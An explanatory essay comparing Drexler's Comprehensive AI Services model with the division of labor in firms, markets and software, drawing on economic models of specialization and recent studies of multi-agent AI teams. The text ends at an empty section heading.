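# AI services compared with the division of labor in firms, economies and software

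## What does the AI services model borrow from economies, firms and software?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of the form very capable AI could take. In this model, general intelligence is a property of a growing system of task-focused AI services. One service might translate documents and another might design aircraft, while others develop new services for tasks the existing ones cannot do. Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report published through the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

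Drexler wrote against the view, then common in discussions of AI risk, that the thing to plan for is a unified agent, a single AI system that pursues broad goals across many domains and can improve its own design. (Most authors write "AGI agent", AGI being short for artificial general intelligence.) The two models differ in where AI's abilities are located, but not in how much AI will eventually be able to do. Drexler treated the "C" in CAIS as equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A unified agent does its own AI research internally, where outsiders can see little of it. Under CAIS, AI development is a separate activity with separate tools. A translation system, for example, contains no machinery for building AI systems, and its developers can test it at length before anyone relies on it. Drexler did not claim that this guarantees safety, since people could use such services to build a dangerous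 agent.

If powerful AI does come as services, keeping it safe looks more like running an economy, auditing a company or maintaining a large program than like shaping one mind. People have done all three for a long time, with mixed results. The idea has also gained ground since 2019. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites CAIS as a precedent for its "patchwork AGI", in which general ability first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, credits Drexler with having sensed before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services.

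### Some terms

An AI service is an AI system defined by the task it performs for a user or another system, regardless of its internal design. A module is a part of a system that engineers can change internally without changing the other parts. A company that sells translation and summarization from one language model offers two services but may have only one module, because retraining the model to translate better may also change the summaries. An interface is the agreed way in which two parts exchange information, material or requests.

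Dividing work creates coordination costs, the costs of making separately done tasks fit together, including communication, delay, conflict and error. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives an example from AI development. Building a specialized model used to take months of collaboration between machine-learning engineers and experts in the relevant field, a barrier that Drexler thinks newer tools are removing. Transaction costs are narrower. They are the costs of using a market, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on terms, checking delivery and enforcing the deal. A company that moves a task in-house avoids most of the task's transaction costs but still has to coordinate it with other work.

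### What Drexler took from firms and from software

Drexler argues that organizations already have superhuman abilities. A corporation can do what no employee could because its people know different things and do different jobs. He briefly mentions Adam Smith's pin factory, but his argument is about knowledge. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and merging the daily work would bring little benefit. Building and running a chemical plant requires someone to manage across these fields, but what that manager needs to know only partly overlaps with what each specialist knows. Drexler expects AI systems to divide work in the same way because he thinks the divisions come from the tasks rather than the people doing them. A single opaque system that did the whole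 job would have to reproduce the divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

Drexler also had some evidence from machines. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues built a translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts had identical designs but came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training, and this arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. This is good evidence that dividing labor helps inside a machine. But the experts were parts of one network, so the result is much weaker evidence for dividing labor among separate services with interfaces that people can examine, as CAIS requires.

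Drexler took a way of describing systems from software engineering. Programmers separate what a component does from how it does it. They hide its data from other components so that they can't tamper with it, a practice called encapsulation, and they often arrange programs as clients, which send requests, and servers, which answer them. A web browser can use a search engine without containing any of the search engine's code. Drexler proposed looking at AI in the same way, by starting from a desired behavior and asking which combination of more specialized providers could supply it, including providers that only coordinate the others. This approach works in software because a programmer who can rely on an interface doesn't have to keep the rest of the program in mind.

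For safety, though, the model relies mostly on competition and mutual checking. Engineers building a complex system compare several proposals, have them independently reviewed, and assign one team to attack another's work. Drexler argued that separate AI services could fill all of these roles. Unified agents might not be able to, because some theorists expected them to converge on the same knowledge and objectives until they were in effect one agent. He stated explicitly that the checks depend on diversity among the systems, which is a demanding condition. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage of AI collectives that the members may be copies of a single base model, which reduces conflict within the group. Copies may well be easier to coordinate, but they are also likely to share blind spots, which makes them poor reviewers of each other's work.

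### Agoric computing

The market side of the idea is three decades older than the report. Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed "agoric" software systems in *Markets and Computation*, naming them after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson sees CAIS as built on that earlier vision.

Miller and Drexler began with the history of programming. The first programs were small enough for one person to plan. As programs grew, one part would change data that another relied on, causing bugs. Encapsulation gave each part a protected space, and they wrote that computer science had thereby "reinvented the notion of property rights". Programs still did not trade, but in an agoric system, the owners of processor time and memory charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to whatever it serves, perhaps adding a royalty, and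 the user at the end of the chain pays the total.

Prices then guide decisions that a central scheduler would otherwise make by fixed rules. For example, a program that has computed a result must decide whether to keep it in memory. It compares the rent on the memory with the expected rate of requests multiplied by the cost of recomputing the result, and keeps the result if the rent is lower. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and programs discard the least useful stored results without needing any information about the cause of the scarcity.

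Miller and Drexler expected very small programs to group into "firms", because trading separately would lose them more in accounting and negotiation than they gained. The result would be "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They also recognized that programs differ from people. An operator can copy a specialized program almost instantly and reduce the number of copies without human anguish. A computer system can also make a rule impossible to break, while a legal system can only punish violations. Miller and Drexler argued that human society as a whole may be the most intelligent system known, given the range of goals it can achieve, although it typically has no goals of its own. This argument separates intelligence from individuality and will, a distinction that CAIS also depends on.

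The paper gives three reasons why agoric systems had not caught on by 1988. In small systems, the overhead of a market outweighs its benefits. Better programming tools had let single teams manage ever larger programs, and academics already rewarded useful software with reputation. Cloud companies now rent out computing by the second, which is a kind of market, but the parts of an ordinary program still do not trade resources with one another, most likely because they have the same owner. Trade is most useful between parties with different aims and private knowledge, and inside one company's software an engineer can usually just decide which part of the program gets memory.

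Drexler's recent writing draws more on institutions than on markets, and authority takes the role that prices had in his 1988 work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence a resource rather than an entity and bases his model on how people run large projects. Competing teams draw up plans, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems.

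### Why there is no global monopoly

In an economy, no single company supplies everything. A bakery does not build its own ovens or write its own accounting software, because specialists can do both more cheaply. By analogy, when an AI system needs a task done, calling on a specialized service will be cheaper than acquiring the ability, and a unified agent would be as out of place among AI services as a global monopoly would be among firms.

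The analogy has an exception, because making two things together sometimes costs less than making them separately. A bakery that has already heated its ovens for bread, for example, can add cakes at little extra cost. Economists call this an economy of scope. If such savings extended across the whole economy, one firm would end up doing everything. They evidently don't, partly because coordination gets harder as an organization grows. But that has been observed in organizations made of people, so it doesn't settle how far the savings would extend for software.

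Tomašev and colleagues base their version on price. They argue that the most capable models are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the top models became much cheaper, custom models might still cost slightly less. This reasoning applies easily to AI because it assumes only that computing costs money. However, it supports using cheap models more strongly than using specialized ones, because a small general-purpose model is also cheap.

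### How to test an analogy

A comparison between AI services and firms, economies or software is useful only to the extent that the same cause operates in both. Testing it means identifying what produces the pattern in the familiar case and checking whether that cause is also present in AI services.

Miller and Drexler wrote that the argument for their proposal, agoric systems, "cannot rest on analogy alone", because human markets consist of intelligent people and the programs of the 1980s were simple. They turned to laboratory auctions in which participants could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens, without talking or knowing what the others wanted. Prices still converged rapidly on the level that economic theory considers optimal. The researcher Spencer Star had reached comparable efficiency with software traders that followed simple decision procedures. Traders do not seem to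 need much intelligence for a market to work, at least in auctions of this type, so the simplicity of programs was no objection to the proposal.

Drexler used translation as his example of a safe service. Companies hire translators partly because a person needs years to learn a language and cannot spend those years learning something else. This reason is much weaker for AI because a developer can train a model once and copy it, and the language models in common use translate alongside everything else they do. Drexler expected the task of translation to stay narrow, but not the system's knowledge. He thought that translation would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering.

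Translation also has a simple interface. Text goes in, text comes out, and the job is over, whether a person or a machine does it. This lets a customer replace one translator with another. A company can also pay a second translator to check the first, which is useful because two people tend to make different mistakes. Two services that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, and we can't tell how often from the history of translation agencies. A single comparison can therefore hold for one cause and fail for another, so there is no single answer to whether AI is like an economy.

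### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and accepted a good part of it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services could probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

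Ngo argued that many complex tasks cannot be divided cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and revise it as he went. He could not see how a service that understood ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays. People also reuse most of the same mental faculties across most of their tasks. If AI services need shared faculties too, it may be more efficient to merge the services than to build the same abilities repeatedly. Ngo also expected systems that learn their own structure in training to outperform systems with human-readable divisions. If any component that does useful computation counts as a service, he argued, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and the term excludes nothing. CAIS therefore makes a real claim only if each service performs a specific, known task.

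Drexler replies to the first half of the dilemma that broad knowledge does not bring broad purposes, and that a system optimized hard for a bounded task has no resources to spare for anything else. Hanson answered the critics with what economists know about the size of firms. Neither reply removes the dilemma, because it depends on how much ability a service loses when its developers keep it bounded enough to check, and on how much a group of services loses to coordination. If both losses are small, some services will be weak enough to check and still strong enough to combine. If either loss is large, developers will have a reason to build the unified agent instead.

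## Why do people specialize, and do the reasons apply to AI that can be copied?

In Ngo's dilemma, narrowness is a sacrifice that developers make so that people can check a service. Human workers usually gain more from narrowness than they lose, because someone who does one job all day gets better at it. If the same were true of AI, developers would build specialized services simply because they worked better. Whether it is true depends on what causes the gain in people.

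### Causes of human specialization

The standard example is the pin factory in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Ten men divided the work and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not make 20 a day. Splitting the work explains only part of this gain of at least 240 times, because the lone man also lacks training in the trade.

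Smith's figures for nails isolate the effect of practice better. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make only 200 or 300 bad ones in a day. One who sometimes made them could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could each make over 2,300. Smith also thought specialization saves the time people lose when they switch tasks. A country weaver with a small farm loses time walking between the loom and the field, and even inside one workshop a man "saunters a little" before he starts on something new. Finally, Smith thought that people who spend all day on one operation are likely to invent machines for it. He also credited some inventions to "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything and who could combine ideas from distant fields.

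Learning a skill also takes a fixed amount of time, however often the skill is used. If a surgical technique takes 1,000 hours to learn, a surgeon who uses it 1,000 times has spent one hour learning it per operation, while a doctor who uses it ten times has spent 100. Becker and Murphy (1994) note in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that specialists therefore have more reason to spend time learning a skill, and that they also get more practice at it.

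Memory and lifespan limit how many such investments one person can make. In the nineteenth century probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists, according to Becker and Murphy, and by the late twentieth century more than 75 percent of American physicians were. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) models this process for inventors. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying longer or mastering a narrower field, and the narrower their fields, the more they have to work in teams.

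The last cause is comparative advantage, which gives people a reason to specialize even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a lawyer takes one hour to draft a contract and half an hour to write a letter, while a clerk takes four hours to draft a contract and one hour to write a letter. If the clerk hands one contract to the lawyer, he gains time for four letters and she loses time for two, so together they finish the same number of contracts and two more letters. The gain exists only because the lawyer's hours are limited, since with unlimited time she could do everything herself.

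People differ from birth, but Becker and Murphy, like Smith, think that specialization produces most comparative advantages, so their model starts with identical workers.

### How coordination costs limit the division of labor

All of these causes push toward narrower jobs, so something must limit them. Smith thought it was mainly the size of the market, since a village can't keep a specialist busy. Becker and Murphy reply that any large city has many pediatricians with much the same skills, which a shortage of customers alone can't explain. They also ask why Smith's pin factories didn't merge and divide the work more finely. They propose that the cost of coordination sets the limit. Parents often don't know what is wrong with a sick child, and if every pediatrician treated a single disease, the parents would have to visit several.

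In the model, making a product requires a continuous range of tasks, and the task with the lowest output determines total output. Workers divide the time they have for each task between learning it and doing it. Output on a task is the time spent doing it multiplied by productivity, and productivity is proportional to H^γ × L^θ, where H is general knowledge and L is the time spent learning the task. The positive exponents γ and θ determine how strongly H and L raise productivity.

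The best plan is to spend a fixed share of the time, θ/(1+θ), on learning. If a worker has T hours for a task, output on it is then proportional to H^γ × T^(1+θ). In a team of n members, each member takes 1/n of the tasks and so has n times as long for each one. This multiplies output on every task by n^(1+θ). Dividing by the n members gives the output per member before coordination costs:

B(H, n) = A × H^γ × n^θ, where A is a constant.

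The coordination cost per member, C(n), also rises with the size of the team. In a larger team, each member gets a smaller share of the output and so has more reason to shirk. More people can hold up the work to demand a bigger share, and messages have more chances to go wrong. Net output per member is B(H, n) − C(n), and the best team size is where one more member would add as much to the cost per member as to the benefit per member.

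Suppose θ is one half, A × H^γ is 10 and the coordination cost is n. Net output per member is then 10√n − n.

| Team size | Benefit from skill | Coordination cost | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An additional member raises the benefit by about 5/√n and the cost by 1. The two are equal at n = 25, where each member produces 25 units, compared with 9 for a person working alone. When θ is one half, everyone spends a third of their time learning, whatever the size of the team. But members of a team of 25 spend that third on one twenty-fifth of the tasks, so they study each task 25 times as long and become five times as productive at it.

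In this model, workers specialize more narrowly as general knowledge grows, because knowledge makes the time spent learning a special skill more productive. If that growth doubles the benefit term to 20√n, the best team grows from 25 members to 100. The history of medicine fits this pattern. The model also implies that AI would not stop needing to specialize just because it knew more than people do. Copying, however, can break the link between skill and team size.

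### The same model with copies

If a developer trains one system until it is as skilled as the 25-member team at every task, and then copies it, each copy has a benefit term of 50 whether it works alone or with others. A copy working alone has a coordination cost of 1, so it yields 49. Two copies that divide the work yield 48 each, and 25 copies yield 25 each, no more than each person on the team. A customer with more work can run more copies, but each copy should do whole jobs. Becker and Murphy note in passing that, in general, one-member teams are efficient if B does not depend on n and coordination costs rise with n.

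People sometimes learn a second field instead of relying on a specialist, if the learning doesn't require too much investment. An economist who works on legal questions can cooperate with a lawyer or get a law degree, which reduces the need to coordinate. Joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, and Becker and Murphy explain this by the much greater investment that a medical degree requires. The developer of an AI system pays to train it in a second field only once, and each further copy has that training at almost no extra cost.

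The figure of 49 depends on the assumptions that the developer can spread the cost of training over many copies and that a broad system costs no more to run than a narrow one.

Drexler's own report gives good reasons for the assumption about training. It contrasts human learning, in which teaching elementary mathematics takes millions of person-years every year, with machine learning, in which a trained skill can be downloaded as software. If N agents share one training process, the training cost per agent is 1/N of the total. Training can also combine the agents' experience, as when a carmaker trains its self-driving software on data from its whole fleet.

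In the worked example, suppose training the system takes 4,800 units. If the developer runs only 200 copies, each has to cover 24 of those units and yields 25 after doing so, the same as a member of the human team. With 4,800 copies, each covers one unit and yields 48. The number of copies has the role that Smith gave to the size of the market. A skill that millions of customers want is worth building into a general model, but a procedure that only one factory uses may not be. Someone may still have to train a small specialized system for that procedure or write it down for a general model to read.

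All copies of a model share one training process, which tends to favor one large model over several smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. In its simplified analysis, total output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing used to run the model and T is the computing used to train it. Epoch AI thinks c is probably around 1, but is very uncertain. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computing quadruples output. By the same formula, a developer who divides both equally between two separately trained models gets half the output of a single model, unless each model needs less training because its job is narrower. The formula holds only over a limited range, since developers can trade training computing for running computing over perhaps a few orders of magnitude.

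Much of what a model learns, such as how to read instructions and follow an argument, is useful in every subject. Suppose that each of 100 tasks takes 10 units of training, 9 of which go to this common knowledge. Training 100 systems from scratch then takes 1,000 units, while training one system on everything takes 109. Specialists might need less training in total if their subjects had nothing in common.

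The assumption about running costs is weaker. Suppose breadth adds b units to the running cost of a system that can do every task, and b/n units to that of a system covering 1/n of the tasks. The net output of each system in a team of n is then 50 − b/n − n. If b is 25, a system working alone yields 24, while five specialists yield 40 each, so dividing the labor makes sense again. If b is below 2, a system working alone still has the highest net output per system.

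No one has a general figure for b. Networks built from many small experts, like the translation system of Shazeer and colleagues, keep it low because most of their parameters take up memory but need no computation on a given task. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) suggests that breadth takes few parameters for facts and more for skills. A model that does plumbing doesn't need particle physics, but even a small model, with 7 billion parameters, already stores more facts about both than most people know. Complex skills seem to take many more parameters, so Patel expects companies to run "distilled" copies, smaller models trained on the outputs of a large one and specialized by function. Spreading the training cost over thousands of copies makes deep specialization affordable, as it does breadth. Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that this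 picture of automated companies is roughly right, and the boundary between facts and skills is its least certain part.

### The argument that AI will not need an economy

Some critics of the economic view of AI, who count Drexler's services as an example of it, argue that economics studies the consequences of limits that AI will not have. People take years to learn, share what they know slowly and imperfectly through language, and cannot use one brain for law and medicine at the same moment. Human institutions make up for these limits. Prices are useful because information about wants and costs is scattered among many people, and contracts are useful because people cannot verify each other's intentions. An AI that mastered contract law could send the skill to every other copy as a file. A single intelligence that could observe and direct all of its own parts would not need prices or contracts,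 just as the left half of a brain does not need to buy services from the right. On this view, the question for economists is why AI systems would stay separate enough to need trade.

The critics point to the record of specialized AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" from decades of research is that general methods that exploit more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. Companies have announced specialized systems for medical diagnosis or legal reasoning that the next general model then overtook. The leading general models are also best at nearly everything AI can do, with a few exceptions such as the game of Go. This is strong evidence against the expectation that each task would get its own separately trained model.

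The theoretical support is weaker. It comes from idealized models of intelligence such as Solomonoff induction, which combines the forecasts of every computable predictor and gives more weight to those that have been right. The combination does almost as well as the best predictor in it, so in principle one system could replace all the others. But this requires running every predictor, which no actual computer can do in full. The theory shows that a universal system is possible if computing is free, but computing costs bring back the division of labor when b is large.

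People or systems can also specialize without trading. The two halves of the brain do this, with language depending mainly on the left half in most people. A company that owns all of its AI systems can likewise find it worthwhile to give them different work without setting prices between them.

### Context and parallel learning

The main reply to the copying argument is that a system also needs context, the information it has in front of it while it works. A general model may be the best available at both bookkeeping and drug design, but to do either for a particular company it needs that company's records, and the records for one job are mostly useless for the other. Giving the model the records for one job makes it a temporary specialist.

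Copies can pass context to one another as text, but a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, eventually fills up. The alternative is continual learning, in which a model updates its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it works. Developers have not solved this problem, partly because new training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Copying a model's weights duplicates the model, but it does not combine what two copies have learned separately over a year in different jobs.

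Defenders of the copying argument answer that a good summary is usually enough. People become competent at most jobs within about six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general professional skills that an AI would already have. The rest may be little more than learning who the colleagues and customers are and what they want. This seems plausible for many office jobs, but less so for a job such as maintaining an old, poorly documented program, where it is hard to tell in advance which details matter and a summary may leave them out.

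Better communication can make jobs either narrower or broader. In the Becker and Murphy example, halving the coordination cost raises the best team size from 25 to 100, which allows finer specialization. In the model in Dessein and Santos's *Adaptive Organizations* (2006), better communication can have the opposite effect. Each worker sees local information that the others don't, and has to fit the work both to that information and to what the others are doing. An organization can tell everyone to follow a plan fixed in advance, as on an assembly line. Nobody then needs to communicate, and jobs can be very narrow. Or it can let workers adapt to what they see, in which case they have to tell each other about it, and some messages fail. When communication improves, an organization may switch from the fixed plan to adaptation, and it then does better to combine several tasks in one job so that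 fewer messages are needed.

AI agents send messages quickly, but their messages can still leave things out. If the work follows a script, a developer can split it finely among agents. If each agent keeps discovering things that affect the others, it may be better to give one agent the whole job, as long as it fits in that agent's context. Dessein and Santos also found that halfway arrangements tend to do worse than either extreme. If the same is true of AI agents, giving them narrow roles and a lot of discretion may work poorly. That finding is about human workers, though, and only measurements of agent teams can show how often messages between AI agents fail.

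The way machines learn is another reason to expect specialists. Drexler thought that machines, like people, would learn unrelated fields in parallel, because "loosely-coupled bodies of knowledge call for loosely-coupled learning processes". At the time, researchers had trouble getting one system to benefit from training on several games at once, even similar ones, and it seemed unlikely that a single training process could produce both a good driver and a witty conversationalist.

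Large language models have since learned chemistry and finance in the same training run, so the argument no longer shows that unrelated subjects need separate models. One of Drexler's examples now supports broad training instead. A driving system trained only on roads may rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds. Drexler concluded that the driving system should call on a component that understands people in general, but a broadly trained model would already have learned about playgrounds. Parallel learning is a stronger reason for specialization after training. If ten copies of a model work for ten hospitals, each learns different facts, and the copies will grow more specialized until developers can merge what they have learned. Patel imagines a central model that sends out specialized copies and keeps merging their experience back into itself, which would make specialization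 temporary if it worked.

### Which reasons are left

For AI that can be copied, practice and lifespan almost disappear as reasons to specialize. Each of Smith's nail-makers had to practice to become fast, while a new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned, and its skills aren't lost through retirement. AI systems don't idle between jobs either, although they have to process the documents for each new job, which takes some computing.

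The fixed cost of learning still matters for skills with few users. A model's memory is also finite, but it is far larger than a person's, and the limit mostly takes the form of higher running costs. Comparative advantage works differently too. Suppose the lawyer and the clerk are both AI models running on the same chips. If they need equal amounts of computing per hour, the owner should shut down the clerk and run a second copy of the lawyer, because the lawyer is faster at both tasks. If the clerk needs only a third as much, the computing for one hour of the lawyer can run the clerk for three hours. The clerk can use that time to write three letters or three quarters of a contract, while the lawyer's hour produces two letters or one contract. The owner should then have the lawyer draft contracts and the clerk write letters, because each uses less computing than the other for that task.

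Copying also removes an obstacle to specialization. Smith observed that the same man often ploughed, sowed and reaped, because each job was seasonal and nobody could live on just one of them. An AI system that is useful for two weeks a year only needs to be stored for the other fifty. Very narrow services could therefore be viable even when demand is too low to support a human specialist, provided that someone had a reason to build them.

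Privacy is a reason to keep AI instances separate even when their skills are identical. Two companies on opposite sides of a lawsuit may use the same model, but neither wants the other's instance to be able to read its documents. Both would reject a merged system that remembered everything, however efficient it was.

People also divide work so that they can check each other independently, but separate copies of a model are not enough for this. If two checkers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model, however, may miss the same one in ten. A customer who wants an independent check therefore needs a model with different training, though not necessarily a more specialized one.

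AI work may therefore divide along different lines from human work. Two AI services may have the same skills and differ only in the records they hold or the customer they work for, whereas surgeons and pin-makers differ mainly in their skills. This is compatible with CAIS, but the long history of trades splitting into narrower ones is then poor evidence that AI skills will split similarly, except where a broad model costs much more to run than a narrow one.

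## What happens when AI agents divide work among themselves?

In theory, splitting a job among equally skilled copies of a model adds coordination work but no skill. Researchers have compared single agents with multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents, often copies of one model, exchange messages while working on a task. The results support the theory for some kinds of work and contradict it for others.

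People use the word "team" for three different arrangements. A developer can give copies of one model different roles, such as searching and checking. A developer can also combine models that were trained differently, which is the closest of the three to a market of specialized services. Or several copies of a model can do the same work in parallel, with a vote to pick the answer. Parallel copies don't divide labor, but they are often the cheapest alternative to dividing it. A good experiment therefore has to include them as a comparison.

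### A comparison with equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of organizing the agents. The strongest of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

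The five architectures were a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an agent called the orchestrator split the task, assigned the pieces, checked the work and combined the results. Members of a decentralized team debated one another, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) per trial. Without equal budgets, a team could win simply because it did more computing.

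Nearly all the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the study mostly tests the effect of giving those copies different roles. The independent teams were closer to copies running in parallel, but their agents didn't vote on an answer.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with independent team | Change with centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
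| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

In financial analysis, the centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Decentralized teams did best on web research, with a relative gain of 9.2 percent, and on office tasks, with 5.6 percent. The average relative change across all benchmarks and team types was only −0.3 percent, because the effect of using a team varied with the task.

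The logs of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second, and the only necessary step to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent most of its budget on messages. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator had separate findings to combine.

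Teams also needed many more turns, averaging 27.7 for a centralized team against 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team more than tripled them. On a fixed budget, that left each agent little room to reason once a team had more than three or four members. Becker and Murphy assumed that coordination costs per member rise with team size. This evidently holds for these agents too, even though copies of a model have no profits to divide among themselves.

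Kim and colleagues used the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams, in which nobody checked anyone's work, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent teams failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for single agents, while centralized teams were about level with single agents. Checking clearly helps, but the difference in failed tasks is much smaller than the difference in estimated extra work.

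### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the size of the team and several measures of coordination. In this statistical model, adding agents helps less the better a single agent does alone, and starts to hurt once the single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This is because a good agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordinating the team takes as much work as before.

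The model accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). A simpler version without any measures of coordination reaches 0.360, so these measures add very little to predictions of how well a system will do. The full model is better at choosing among architectures. It picked the best of the five for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

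The threshold is uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first, the effect of adding agents when everything else is average, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated tendency for extra agents to help less when a single agent is already strong also loses its significance in a stricter analysis, which allows for results on the same benchmark being related. Some results don't fit the threshold either. Debating teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9 percent of the office tasks, and orchestrators made results worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time. Still, the threshold correctly predicted the result for 94 percent of the 16 pairs of models and benchmarks in software repair and command-line work. It's a reasonable rule of thumb for models of that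 generation, but there is little reason to expect a sharp change at 45 percent.

### When a second cook should specialize

Crafting a wall is a bad job for a team because each step has to wait for the one before. Computer scientists have a formula for this limit, Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up S from spreading a task over several processors:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is how much faster that share becomes. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues used the law in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) to predict when two agents would take different roles in Overcooked, a video game about making soup in a shared kitchen. Their version treats each subtask separately. If subtask i takes a share f<sub>i</sub> of the time and a second cook speeds it up by a factor s<sub>i</sub>, then the overall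 speedup S is 1 divided by the sum of f<sub>i</sub>/s<sub>i</sub> over all subtasks.

Suppose the soup cooks for 10 time steps and the cook spends another 10 fetching and serving. With two pots, both cooks can make whole soups at the same time, so every s<sub>i</sub> is 2 and S is 2. With one pot, a second cook can't speed up the cooking, so S is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. Two generalists would spend much of their time waiting for the pot, so it may be better for one to bring onions while the other serves.

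Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks in 3,200 kitchens and scored each pair's specialization from 0 (both agents did the same mix of actions) to 1 (their actions did not overlap). The larger the speed-up the formula predicted from working in parallel, the less the pairs tended to specialize, with a correlation of about −0.49. In a second experiment with kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.67. The average specialization score there was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

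These agents started with the same design and became different during training, much like Becker and Murphy's identical workers. But the formula assumes that agents are equally capable and predicts that they specialize because equipment and space are scarce. The same reasoning applies to AI that can be copied, since copying a model doesn't provide more equipment or space. Ten coding agents sharing one test server are like cooks sharing one pot. However, the formula leaves out the time and effort that coordination takes, and it predicts speed, whereas Kim and colleagues measured success.

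Agents can also specialize when they shouldn't. In a third experiment, the researchers enlarged the kitchen, which gave agents more space to explore but didn't change the best strategy. For pairs making three-onion soup, the average specialization score rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while their reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. Narrow roles were apparently easier to learn, even though they were worse. Finding specialists in a trained system therefore doesn't prove that specialization was efficient.

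### Parallel copies against assigned roles

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design agent teams automatically with a simple vote, in which one model runs five times and the most common answer is chosen. The vote usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many agents in the designed teams had impressive role names but did much the same thing. The teams clearly helped only on very hard mathematics problems, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models in the test.

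The independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study did badly with the same kind of parallel work, probably because they joined their answers together instead of voting on them. Joining answers keeps all their mistakes.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then designed a team by hand for a synthetic finance task. One agent worked out the structure of the problem, others found the relevant prices and did the calculations, and ordinary code passed the work between them and chose the final answer. This team was more accurate than the automatically designed ones and made better use of its budget. It also balanced accuracy and cost better than the vote did, except with GPT-4o, whose reasoning was too weak. However, the researchers had built the task to suit teams, and some of the team's advantage may come from using code for coordination, since code compares dates without error.

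*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with equal budgets, single agents matched or beat teams in three model families on questions that require linking several facts. The paper explains this using information theory. A message between agents can lose information about the problem but can't add any, so an agent that already has all the information in its context gains nothing from another agent's summary.

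### Newer models

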